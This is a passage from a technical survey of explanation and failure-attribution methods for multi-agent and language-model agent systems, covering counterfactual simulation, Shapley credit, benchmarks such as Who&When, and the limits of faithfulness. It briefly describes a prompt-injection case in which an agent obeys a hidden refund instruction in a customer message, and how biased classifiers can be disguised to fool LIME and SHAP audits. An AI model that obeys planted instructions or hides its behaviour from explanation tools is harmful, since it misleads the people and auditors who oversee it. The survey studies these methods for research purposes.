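Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four driving scenarios and found that the causes it identified agreed with explanations by the experts who had designed the car's planner. When they raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which produced 180 features, CEMA still identified the same main causes. The ranking of causes also changed little with fewer simulations or less accurate predictions of the other vehicles' behaviour. These results show that the method is stable, but they don't rule out bias in its comparison.

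In a user study, 200 people rated explanations from CEMA and the best of those written by 54 other people. The average rating was about 3.3 out of 5. The human explanations scored an estimated 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, a difference the paper reports as not significant ($p=0.21$). A standard error of 0.08 would normally give a $p$ of about 0.05, so the researchers may have corrected for multiple comparisons. People who had seen explanations also trusted autonomous vehicles slightly more, by 0.11 points. Neither result measures whether the explanations were correct.

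### AXIS: a language model that queries the simulator

CEMA's successor, AXIS, replaces the regression with a language model that can query the simulator. According to *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), the simulator overrides an agent's policy, forces the agent to take certain actions, and simulates what follows from a given joint state. The language model stores the results and its intermediate explanations in a memory. Its queries describe high-level actions, which the system translates into simulator commands.

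Forcing an action removes the main bias in CEMA's comparison, because the car now changes lanes in situations where it would normally have stayed in its lane. This would work in most environments for training several agents, as long as their trained policies are available. But unless the simulator also reuses the recorded noise, the result is still a fresh rollout. The language model can also introduce errors, because it selects which alternatives to try and describes the results.

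### Credit for each action in an episode

The methods described so far change one or a few actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) scores every action of an episode at once by treating the actions as players in a Shapley game. The value of a set of actions is the recorded return minus the return the agent would have obtained if a baseline policy had acted at those steps instead.

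A game of skill and luck illustrates how to assign credit to an agent's moves. The agent's opening move selects a branch. On the skill branch, its final move determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward, regardless of the agent's later moves. If the baseline chooses at random and rewards are not discounted, the final move gets a credit of 0.375 and the opening move gets 0.125 after a win on the skill branch. After a win on the luck branch, the final move correctly gets zero.

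However, the opening move gets 0.25 for the lucky win, more than it gets for the skilful one. The credit is positive because the agent might have lost on the other branch. After a loss on the luck branch, the opening move gets −0.25, so its average credit there is zero. The scores separate skill from luck on average, but a single episode's score can still reflect luck.

The scores also depend on the baseline. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline is random actions, nearly all steps get similar credit, because one wrong step would have spoiled the sequence. If the baseline instead heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, since the baseline would have taken them too. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door, and the moves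 in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong.

Li and colleagues mainly use their scores to train agents. When they added noise to the rewards of the skill-and-luck game, their method learned the best policy more reliably than any other they tested. In a task where the agent must make up to 25 correct moves in a row, it was the only method that still worked beyond ten moves, although the extra simulations cancelled out its advantage in total computation. These results show that the scores are useful on average, but not that they explain a particular episode correctly.

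This difference matters for how Li and colleagues handle noise. They assume it is independent for every combination of state and action, so a replay reuses the recorded result wherever the state and action match the record and draws a new one everywhere else. This is the "separate luck" model, in which b would have succeeded with probability 0.5. Li and colleagues point out that the assumption doesn't restrict which environments the method can handle or change the best policy. But it does change the explanation. If the baseline always chooses b, the failed action a gets a blame of 0.5, whereas under Gumbel-Max it would get none.

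Their method is designed for one agent, so at the doorway it would treat the second robot as part of the environment. If the first robot drives instead of waiting, the state and action no longer match the record, so the replay samples the second robot's move again. The robots then jam in only 20% of replays, and driving on is worth 0.895. In the equations of Triantafyllou and colleagues, the second robot has its own noise term, and its move depends only on that term and the state. Its move therefore stays as recorded, the robots are certain to jam, and driving on is worth 0.860.

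## Can a failed run by language-model agents be traced to one agent and one step?

Many teams of agents now consist of language models that take turns writing messages, calling tools and reading each other's output. When such a team fails at a task, its developers have a log of what the agents wrote and want to know what to fix. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that decided the failure.

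Suppose a customer asks for the price of a spare part. A planner passes on the request, a searcher looks up the price in last year's list, and a checker approves that price. The system then sends the customer the wrong price. The searcher made the mistake, but the checker should have caught it.

### When is a step decisive?

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call a step a *decisive error* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest such step:

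$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)}\,t\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z(\tau)=1,\;\; Z\bigl(\tau^{(i,t)}\bigr)=0.$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded run, $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the run after someone replaces agent $i$'s action at step $t$ with a correct one.

Two steps qualify in the example, because the customer would have received the right price if either the searcher or the checker had done its job. The definition picks the searcher because it acted first. Choosing the earliest step is only a convention, and a developer may prefer to improve the checker because it also guards against other mistakes.

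A failed run may also have no decisive step. Suppose the customer asked for a delivery date too, and another agent got that wrong. Correcting only the price or only the date would still leave the other wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The first mistake is then blamed for the whole failure. Taken literally, this assumption would make even a harmless slip decisive if it came first, since everything after it would be put right. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) words the definition slightly differently and lets the rest of the run unfold from the correction, so neither error would be decisive.

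Definitions also disagree when a later agent is responsible for catching mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. The run can still recover until the checker misses the wrong price, so they would blame the checker, whereas under the formula above, the searcher is to blame. Their definition also requires judgement, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and nearly always has some small chance of recovering. Strictly speaking, failure might become inevitable only when the system sends its answer.

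### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs in a data set called Who&When. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for individual tasks, and have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files or calculations.

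Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named one agent and one step for each log. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's labels. The work took about 84 hours.

The researchers tested three ways for a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the labelled step. In *all-at-once*, the model gets the whole log. In *step-by-step*, it sees one step at a time and stops when it finds a mistake. In *binary search*, it repeatedly judges which half of the log contains the mistake.

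The all-at-once method was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and the step-by-step method was best at naming the step, with 14.2%. Both figures are averages over the two kinds of team, with and without the task's correct answer available to the model. Random guessing averages 20.6% for the agent and 11.6% for the step on the same basis, so the best method for finding the step was only 2.6 percentage points better than chance.

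The methods were more useful in aggregate, since all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in Magentic-One. A developer deciding which agent to improve first may not need a correct attribution for every log.

### How far have the scores risen?

Later methods do considerably better on Who&When. Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced CHIEF in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). CHIEF divides a log into subtasks and maps which earlier results each step used. It then has a language model write down what each subtask should have achieved, and works backwards from the subtasks that fell short.

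Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, also traces information backwards from the final answer, and it searches for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful approach. It selects up to four candidate steps, then prompts a language model to choose the one whose repair would have made the run succeed.

The table gives step accuracy on Who&When. Only rows with the same entry in the second column are comparable, because knowing the task's correct answer makes the mistake easier to find.

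| Method | Correct answer available? | Hand-designed team | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Step-by-step, GPT-4o | No | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| CHIEF | No | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | No | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF | Yes | 29.3% | 52.0% |
| FAMAS | Yes | 41.4% | 23.8% |

EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the hand-designed team is about two logs out of 58. The two methods also used different language models, GPT-4o for EMFA and DeepSeek-V3.2 for CHIEF. With three other models, EMFA's score on these logs fell to between 24.6% and 29.3%, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better.

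FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and uses statistics to analyse how the runs differ. It has the highest score on the long logs of the hand-designed team but does little better than chance on the short ones. On the long logs, it used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as CHIEF. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce FAMAS and three other methods that had no runnable code, but could not match the published scores.

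Some other high scores were measured on different data. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.1% for AgentLocate on the generated teams, but it used half of Who&When for training and only part of the rest for testing. Its scores are all multiples of 1/42, so the test set probably had 42 logs. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.3% on another collection of runs, where all-at-once prompting scores 20.5%.

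Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Unlike Who&When, it records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. A language model that could look up individual steps found the labelled step in 30.3% of runs. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to about 17%. A wrong message may come from bad reasoning or bad information, and the message alone often doesn't show which.

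### What the labels establish

The labels in both benchmarks record where experienced developers, after discussion, thought a run went wrong. This makes them useful for testing a tool meant to spare developers from reading the logs. But the definition depends on what would have happened if the error had been corrected, and the annotators judged this from the logs without rerunning the agents.

Independent readers often disagree about the step. Chen and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement before discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They write that the annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves at this stage, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person labelled. The annotators reached unanimous final labels through discussion, so the unanimity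 isn't evidence that three people working separately would find the same step.

Some logs do not contain enough information for a reliable label. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 cases in Who&When and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from the recorded outputs.

Xia and colleagues describe a failed run in which a user asks how much money someone could earn by collecting bottles, based on prices from Wikipedia. A language-model agent acting as a recycling expert repeatedly fails to retrieve the price. Another, acting as a validation expert, then uses an assumed price, and this step is labelled as the error. But the run would presumably also have succeeded if the recycling expert had found the price earlier, so the earliest decisive step could belong to either agent, depending on whether a failed search counts as a mistake.

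A tool that scores 50% on Who&When matches the experts' labels about half of the time. Fixing the steps it names wouldn't necessarily make half of the failed runs succeed. Even a correct answer could count as an error, since the score penalizes any answer that differs from the label.

### Reading the log or rerunning the team

CHIEF and EMFA both have a stage that their developers call counterfactual, in which a language model reasons about what a correction would have done but does not test it. Testing the correction requires an intervention, which means changing the step and running the agents again.

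Chen and colleagues tried a limited version of this. Their method reads the log and proposes up to three candidate errors. For each one, it reruns the team up to that step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected error, and checks whether the next three steps improve. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs out of 220.

They stopped after three steps partly because later randomness would obscure the result. They also found that many failures came from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step might not lead to success. This is a problem for the definition as well as the method, because there may be no decisive step to find if the run is likely to fail whichever single step is corrected.

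### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, measures a step's effect by keeping everything before it, drawing the step again from the same language model with the same input, and letting the agent run to the end. The method repeats this many times and compares the failure rate with the recorded failure. Shah describes it for a single agent, but it could also be applied to a team whose members take turns.

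The method can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model. It bases attribution on redrawing because redrawing doesn't require anyone to supply the correct action.

But redrawing a step also changes everything after it. Suppose the searcher uses the old price list in 30% of runs, and the checker misses an old price half the time. When the checker catches it, the system finds the right price, so the team fails in 15% of runs.

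| Step redrawn | Failure rate afterwards | Reduction from the recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 15% | 0.85 |
| Searcher | 15% | 0.85 |
| Checker | 50% | 0.50 |

The size of the effect from redrawing a step doesn't identify the cause of the failure. The planner did nothing wrong, but it appears to matter as much as the searcher because redrawing its step gives the searcher and the checker another chance. The checker appears to matter least because only its own step is redrawn.

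Shah's solution is to blame the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, called the *point of commitment*. Here it is the checker's step, after which nothing can prevent the failure. With unlimited reruns, Shah's method picks the same step as Chen and colleagues' definition, while Zhang and colleagues' formula again picks a different one.

Which agent gets the blame can depend on the number of reruns. If the checker caught only 2% of wrong prices, it would probably catch none in 20 reruns, so the blame would fall on the searcher. In a thousand reruns, it would catch about 20, and the blame would move to the checker.

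Shah models the run as a structural causal model, but the later steps draw new randomness, so the result is a fresh rollout. Shah notes that reusing the randomness is hard for language models, because their inputs soon differ between the original run and the new one.

### Dividing the blame between steps

When a failure requires two mistakes, naming one step hides the other. Shah therefore also estimates Shapley values, with the steps as players. The value of a set $S$ is the failure rate when the steps in $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent draws all the others again:

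$$v(S)=P(\text{failure}\mid\text{steps in }S\text{ as recorded}).$$

In the price example, the failure rate is 0.15 with no steps kept, 0.5 with only the search kept, 0.3 with only the approval kept, and 1 with both. The searcher's Shapley value is 0.525, the checker's is 0.325, and the planner's is zero, as it should be. The searcher's value is higher than the checker's because its mistake is less common.

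Shah tested the method on artificial problems with known answers. In one, the second of three steps determined the outcome, and the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified it. In another, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong. Those steps had estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step scored about zero. The estimates are close to the exact values of 0.455 each, which follow if each of the two steps went wrong 30% of the time, as the reported total implies. The scores summed to 0.909, close to the exact 0.91, but this is weaker evidence because Shapley estimates add up to the total effect even if they divide it wrongly.

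These tests omit a common situation in real logs, where one step only carries out what an earlier step decided. In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey and then calls the refund tool. Shah argues that blaming the call would be a mistake, because it only carries out the decision. But if the recorded call is kept, the refund goes out even when the agent decides differently. If the agent decides to refund in 30% of runs, the decision and the call each get a Shapley value of 0.35, so the call gets half of the blame.

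Redrawing also misses mistakes that an agent makes every time. If the searcher always used the old list, redrawing its step would never produce the right price, and its Shapley value would be zero. The method would assign all the blame to the checker, although replacing the list would fix the problem. Forcing the correct action would reveal the searcher's mistake, but someone would first have to know the correct price.

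The demonstrations use simulated tools, since rerunning a real refund would have consequences. Shah reports no results on Who&When.

Shapley estimates can also be noisier than leave-one-out comparisons for the same number of reruns. Leave-one-out keeps every recorded step except one, so only one failure rate is unknown. For the searcher, 100 reruns give an effect of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.05. A basic Shapley estimate uses the same 100 reruns as 50 pairs, with and without the recorded search, in randomly chosen orders of the steps. Both runs in a pair can vary, and so can the set of other steps kept, which raises the standard error to about 0.08. It would need about three times as many reruns to match leave-one-out's precision. With few reruns, leave-one-out can therefore rank the steps more reliably, even though it doesn't divide shared blame properly.

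### Credit without reruns

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) computes Shapley values from a single log, which avoids the noise and extra computation of reruns. A language model identifies the pieces of information that contribute to the final answer and traces each one back through the agents that introduced, passed on or transformed it. The method then works out which sets of agents are sufficient to produce each piece.

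In one of their examples, agent B supplies evidence and agent E turns it into the answer. Agent C also rewrites B's evidence. Judging from the log, two sets of agents may seem sufficient, {B, E} and {B, C, E}, but the second is redundant because B and E are enough without C. B and E therefore each get half the credit, and C gets none. If either of two agents alone could have supplied the answer, each would also get half.

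The researchers tested the method on a team of three agents that answers medical questions. Its ranking of the agents largely matched the ranking from ordinary Shapley values, with a Kendall correlation of 0.814, where 1 means identical rankings. It needed 85.7% fewer calls to the language model, the saving expected from analysing one run instead of a separate run for each of the seven non-empty subsets of agents.

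Jiang and colleagues prove that their scores equal ordinary Shapley values under certain conditions, including that the order of the agents doesn't matter. The method also assumes that if an agent were missing, no other agent would supply its information. In a real team, the planner might look up the price itself if the searcher were absent. A language model builds the map of who contributed what, so the researchers do not claim that there is one correct map, but they report similar scores when different models build it.

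A more serious limitation for failures is that an agent can do harm without adding any information to the answer. In the price example, the checker only approved what the searcher had found. Tracing the price to its source would lead to the searcher and give the checker little or no credit, although a better checker would have prevented the failure. Jiang and colleagues found similar cases in larger teams, where disrupting a single low-scoring agent sometimes caused a large drop in performance.

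## Why can an explanation look right and still be wrong?

Suppose a robot stops for one step at every doorway, because during training another robot came through almost every time. One day it stops while a second robot happens to be approaching. An explanation that attributes the stop to the second robot would satisfy a supervisor, but the first robot would have stopped at an empty doorway too. The explanation is *plausible*, meaning it makes sense to people, but it isn't *faithful*, because it doesn't reflect what the decision depended on.

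### Nothing to check the explanation against

We can check a classifier's predictions against the correct labels, but we have no list of the inputs a trained network relied on to check an explanation against. Counterfactual outcomes are harder still to check, because even complete data may not determine how chance events would have turned out.

People tend to read their own expectations into an explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, describes fieldwork with a corporate data-science team. Its managers immediately judged a model useful because some highly weighted features matched their business intuitions. When other weights ran against intuition, a data scientist reminded them that models use complex mathematics to find things people may not understand. Reasoning this way, they could not have treated any list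 of weights as evidence against the model.

We can test an explanation by changing the inputs it names, but reasonable tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. If an explanation is faithful, the output should hardly fall when we keep only the named inputs (a *sufficiency* test) and should fall a lot when we remove them (a *comprehensiveness* test).

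Suppose a robot waits with probability 0.9 if a second robot is in the doorway and facing it. Otherwise, it waits with probability 0.5 if its shelf is heavy and 0.1 if the shelf is light. The second robot is in the doorway and facing the first, the shelf is heavy, and the first robot waits. One explanation attributes the wait to the heavy shelf, and another attributes it to the second robot's heading.

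| Explanation | Probability of waiting if only the named input stays | Probability of waiting if only the named input goes |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy shelf | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second robot's heading | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The shelf scores higher on the sufficiency test because it keeps the probability at 0.5 by itself, but the heading scores higher on the comprehensiveness test because removing the shelf changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, which have to be justified by the purpose of the explanation. A supervisor who wants to get the robot moving should care more about the heading.

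This problem affects every type of explanation, but a narrower claim often avoids it. One query can check whether the robot would drive on with a particular altered observation, but it doesn't establish that the difference between the two observations is *the* reason the robot waited.

### Inputs the agent never meets

LIME, marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients run the policy on observations that it would rarely or never receive, and many generated counterfactual states have the same problem. This is almost unavoidable when some inputs are calculated from others. If a robot receives its distance from the doorway, its speed and its time of arrival, changing only one of them makes it inconsistent with the other two. The network's output then depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

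A dishonest developer can take advantage of this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built disguised classifiers from three parts:

1. A biased model decides by a sensitive feature alone. For example, it predicts that a defendant will reoffend if and only if the defendant is African-American.
2. A harmless model uses only features unrelated to the sensitive one.
3. A detector learns to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP would make of them.

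The disguised classifier passes real records to the biased model and everything else to the harmless one, so real people get the biased decisions. LIME and SHAP build their explanations from altered copies of the records, so the explanations mostly describe the harmless model.

The table gives results for a harmless model with one feature. The middle columns show how often the disguise moved the top score away from the sensitive feature in cases held back from training. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the biased model.

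| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguises for LIME always made the same decisions as the biased model. Those for SHAP matched it less often, because the detector mistook some real records for altered copies and sent them to the harmless model. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless model used two features, and the disguise succeeded in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, which spreads credit over several features when no single one stands out.

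The experiments cover only classifiers, but the same trick should work on a robot's policy. A manufacturer could use it to hide that its robots push ahead of another company's. Altered observations might even be easier to detect in a warehouse, since many of them describe impossible situations.

The best defence is to query the policy only on observations it actually encounters, as Beechey and colleagues do in SVERL. A policy that hides its bias on unrealistic inputs would then produce its biased outputs. The drawback, as with conditional SHAP generally, is that an input can get credit merely because it is correlated with one that the policy uses.

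The scores also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a redundant feature. Suppose a robot drives on with probability 0.9 if its shelf is light and the doorway is empty, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. When both hold, the shelf and the doorway each get a conditional score of 0.3. Now suppose there is also a lamp that is green exactly when the doorway is empty, and the network ignores it. The shelf's score rises to 0.33, while the doorway and the lamp get 0.13 each. The shelf now seems two and a half times as important as the doorway, although the robot behaves as before. If the doorway were a protected characteristic and the lamp a stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could disagree because only one of them listed the lamp.

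Even when every query uses a state the agent visits, SVERL's outcome scores can depend on states it would never otherwise reach, because they follow the agent after it has acted on partial information.

LIME, marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients can safely be used to describe how much the network's output changes when its inputs change. That description remains true on impossible inputs, but it is then doubtful whether it shows what the robot relies on at work.

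### What a complete score cannot establish

Even if every altered input is realistic and every calculation exact, a score may not answer a simple question about the policy. Suppose a robot measures its distance from another robot, which is now 5 metres away. Three policies give these probabilities of driving on:

| Distance | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
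| 4 m | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 m (actual) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 m | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Distance is the only input, so a complete method must attribute the whole 0.4 difference from the baseline to it under all three policies. But moving the other robot one metre further away makes driving more likely under A, makes it less likely under B, and does not change the probability under C. A fourth policy could match A from 4 to 6 metres but give driving a probability of 0.5 at the baseline. Distance would then score zero, although the robot would be just as sensitive to it in that range as under A.

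Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen at any input. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues count SHAP and Integrated Gradients among such methods.
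- The baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about, as 1 metre lies outside 4 to 6 metres.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to behave in one way inside that range and in almost any way outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

The theorem applies to any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. The rule's chance of being right about the rising model it handles worst and its chance of being right about the falling model it handles worst add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin. The proof works like the table, by showing that for any behaviour near the actual input and any score, some model has both.

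The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce a policy like B, so the researchers also consider a simple family of models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. They state that at $x=1$ the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. This holds if the baseline values average zero, but not for every baseline their statement allows. With $n=2$ and a single baseline value of 0.9, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. Their tests on networks trained on eight standard data sets provide stronger evidence. In almost all cases, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at finding the direction in which to change an input and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it.

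Their own remedy is to ask the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input, and we want to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random points then detects it with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

without false alarms. For $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give a 92% chance. With ten inputs that may interact, it takes about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. For the robot, two queries at 4 and 6 metres would answer the supervisor's question, as long as both are observations that could occur.

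The theorem doesn't cover LIME or SARFA, because their scores don't have to add up to a total, though they can fail in other ways. It may not cover conditional SHAP either when inputs are dependent, because conditional SHAP then breaks the linearity condition. But with a single input, completeness alone causes the problem. The narrower claim that distance accounts for a rise of 0.4 over the baseline is true of policies A, B and C, but it isn't enough to predict what a small change would do.

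*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no complete ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be both faithful to the model and stable across retraining. The argument requires only that equally good models can rely on different inputs. One training run might produce a robot that relies on the doorway, and the next a robot that relies on the other robot's heading, so a faithful ranking would have to change between them. A ranking can still explain one particular trained robot, but the argument is a reason not to conclude from that robot which inputs matter for the task.

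### The axioms divide a total, but users ask other questions

The Shapley axioms determine only how to divide a total. Kumar and colleagues object that users seldom ask for such a division and instead want to know what would change a decision, or whether the reasons for it are acceptable.

One of their examples is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each averaging zero. With three inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20. If any input is unknown, the product averages zero, so each input gets the same score, 20/3. But raising the first input by one adds 20 to the output, raising the second adds 10, and raising the third adds only 2. The equal scores correctly divide the 20, but they are useless for deciding which input to change.

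Research has found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP implicitly compares the output with its average, which may not match any real situation. In the conditional version of the doorway example, the robot's probability of driving averaged 0.5 but was always either 0.1 or 0.9. A supervisor is more likely to ask why the robot drove rather than waited than why its probability of driving differed from the average.

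*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a stricter definition of relevance, under which an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision. Suppose a robot drives whenever the doorway is empty or the other robot faces away, and all four combinations are equally common. The doorway is now empty, and the other robot faces the first one. The empty doorway guarantees that the first robot drives, so the other robot's heading is irrelevant. The heading's Shapley value is nevertheless −0.125, compared with 0.375 for the doorway. The paper proves that for some functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one.

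The score of −0.125 can be defended, because someone who knows only that the other robot faces the first one should expect driving to be less likely, and the score measures that. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. The objection therefore applies to Shapley scores for features whenever someone reads them as advice or as reasons. It is weaker for scores that divide a team's reward among agents, because there the user may want to divide a total.

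### When the test itself causes the damage

In a sequential task, hiding an input can change everything that follows. In the earlier doorway example, hiding the approaching robot for one step caused a jam and lowered the return from 0.895 to 0.860, so observing that robot was worth 0.035. That value is based on an assumed delay of only five steps from the jam.

But a robot that always waited during training may never have been in a jam. It might stay stuck permanently and get a return of 0. The observation would then get a score of 0.895, about 25 times as high, although it led to the same decision to wait. Most of this score measures the robot's lack of practice at clearing jams. To separate the two effects, one could let a planner that can clear jams take over after the altered step. If the return then falls by only 0.035, the remaining 0.860 is due to the robot's poor recovery.

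This problem affects SVERL's outcome scores, masks that randomise actions, Shapley values for agents and simulated counterfactual outcomes. Hiding the input only in the explained state, as SVERL does by default, limits the disturbance but can't remove it, since one wrong move was enough here. Scores for action probabilities avoid the problem because they don't simulate later steps. The larger score is still useful because it correctly predicts the loss if the robot's sensor failed for that one step.

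### Teammates that rely on conventions

Agents that train together can settle on arbitrary conventions. Suppose two robots meet in a wide corridor. If each keeps to its own right, or each to its own left, they pass and the team earns 10. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they block each other and the team earns nothing. This pair has learned to keep right. To measure what one robot contributes, we replace it and see how much the team loses.

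| Replacement | Team's reward | Score of the replaced robot |
|---|---|---|
| Another robot that keeps right | 10 | 0 |
| A robot that picks a side at random | 5 | 5 |
| A robot from a team that keeps left | 0 | 10 |

The robot from the other team is as good at its job as the one it replaces, but it does worse than a robot that picks a side at random. The score of 10 reflects a mismatch between conventions, and a supervisor could easily mistake it for exceptional skill. Averaging the score over replacements from many separately trained teams doesn't remove the effect of conventions. If half of the replacements keep left, the average is 5, which mostly measures how common each convention is.

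The problem affects leave-one-out scores and Shapley values for agents, and any other method that replaces one partner's behaviour. Scores for the inputs of a single robot's policy avoid it unless someone simulates what happens next. The problem can also occur in teams of language models. For example, a planner that writes dates with the day first may look indispensable only because the checker accepts only that order. A more capable planner that puts the month first would make the team fail.

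One can still make a narrower claim that names the replacement, such as "this team loses 10 if we swap in that model". This may be exactly the right number for a warehouse about to buy new robots, but it doesn't rank the old robot against the new one in general.

### Partners that adapt

A final difficulty arises when the question is about an agent's policy instead of a single action. Suppose a robot always waits at the doorway and its partner always drives. With the returns used earlier, the waiting robot gets 0.895 and its partner gets 0.904, but if both drive, they jam and each gets 0.860. For simplicity, assume that waiting delays a robot by one step whatever the other robot does.

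To measure how much the first robot gains from its habit of giving way, we have to compare its return of 0.895 with the return it would get without the habit, and that second return depends on the partner.

| Without the habit of giving way | First robot's return | Value of the habit |
|---|---|---|
| First always drives, partner still drives | 0.860 | +0.035 |
| First always drives, partner learns to wait | 0.904 | −0.009 |
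| Both retrain, and the first ends up driving while the partner waits | 0.904 | −0.009 |
| Both retrain, and the first ends up waiting again | 0.895 | 0 |
| Both retrain, and each ends up driving about one time in five | 0.895 | 0 |

Giving way is sensible if the partner's policy is fixed, but it is a small sacrifice if the partner adapts. If both robots retrain, there are three *equilibria*, meaning combinations of policies in which neither robot can do better by changing only its own. In one of them, each robot drives with probability 0.204, which makes driving and waiting equally good for the other, and the two jam in about 4% of meetings.

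The rewards favour neither robot, so they don't determine which one gives way, and that may depend on the random starting point of training. A report that giving way is "worth 0.035" therefore relies on an assumption that the supervisor may not notice, and changing that assumption can reverse the sign.

An explanation of a single decision can reasonably hold the partner's policy fixed, because deployed robots usually don't retrain during an episode. With a fixed policy, the partner can still react to what it observes, and a language-model partner can react to new messages. An explanation that states this assumption avoids the problem of several equilibria. The assumption affects Shapley values for agents, counterfactual outcomes and any other score that depends on a partner's response, but not scores for one policy's action probabilities.

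The assumption of a fixed partner fails when someone uses the same number to redesign the team, for instance to decide whether new robots should give way. One could then retrain the whole team several times with the change and report the range of results. In this example, if training always reached an equilibrium, the value of the habit would range from −0.009 to 0, which excludes the fixed-partner value of +0.035.

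## Which tests have been tried, and what did they show?

Suppose the robot that stops at every doorway out of habit makes one of its stops as another robot approaches, and an explanation attributes the stop to the other robot. A simple test is to remove the other robot from the simulation. The first robot still stops, so the explanation fails. Researchers have tried this kind of test and several others, but most published explanations of agents have never been tested in any of these ways.

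### Changing the game to check a claim

Many claims about game-playing agents come from saliency maps. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small region of the screen at a time. The score of the region around pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\bigl\|\pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I'_{ij})\bigr\|^2,$$

where $I$ is the screen, $I'_{ij}$ is the copy with the blurred region, and $\pi_u$ is the list of logits for all actions. Their Pong agent often won with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. While it prepared this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. This is plausible, but the map doesn't test it. One would have to change the opponent and check whether the agent still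 wins.

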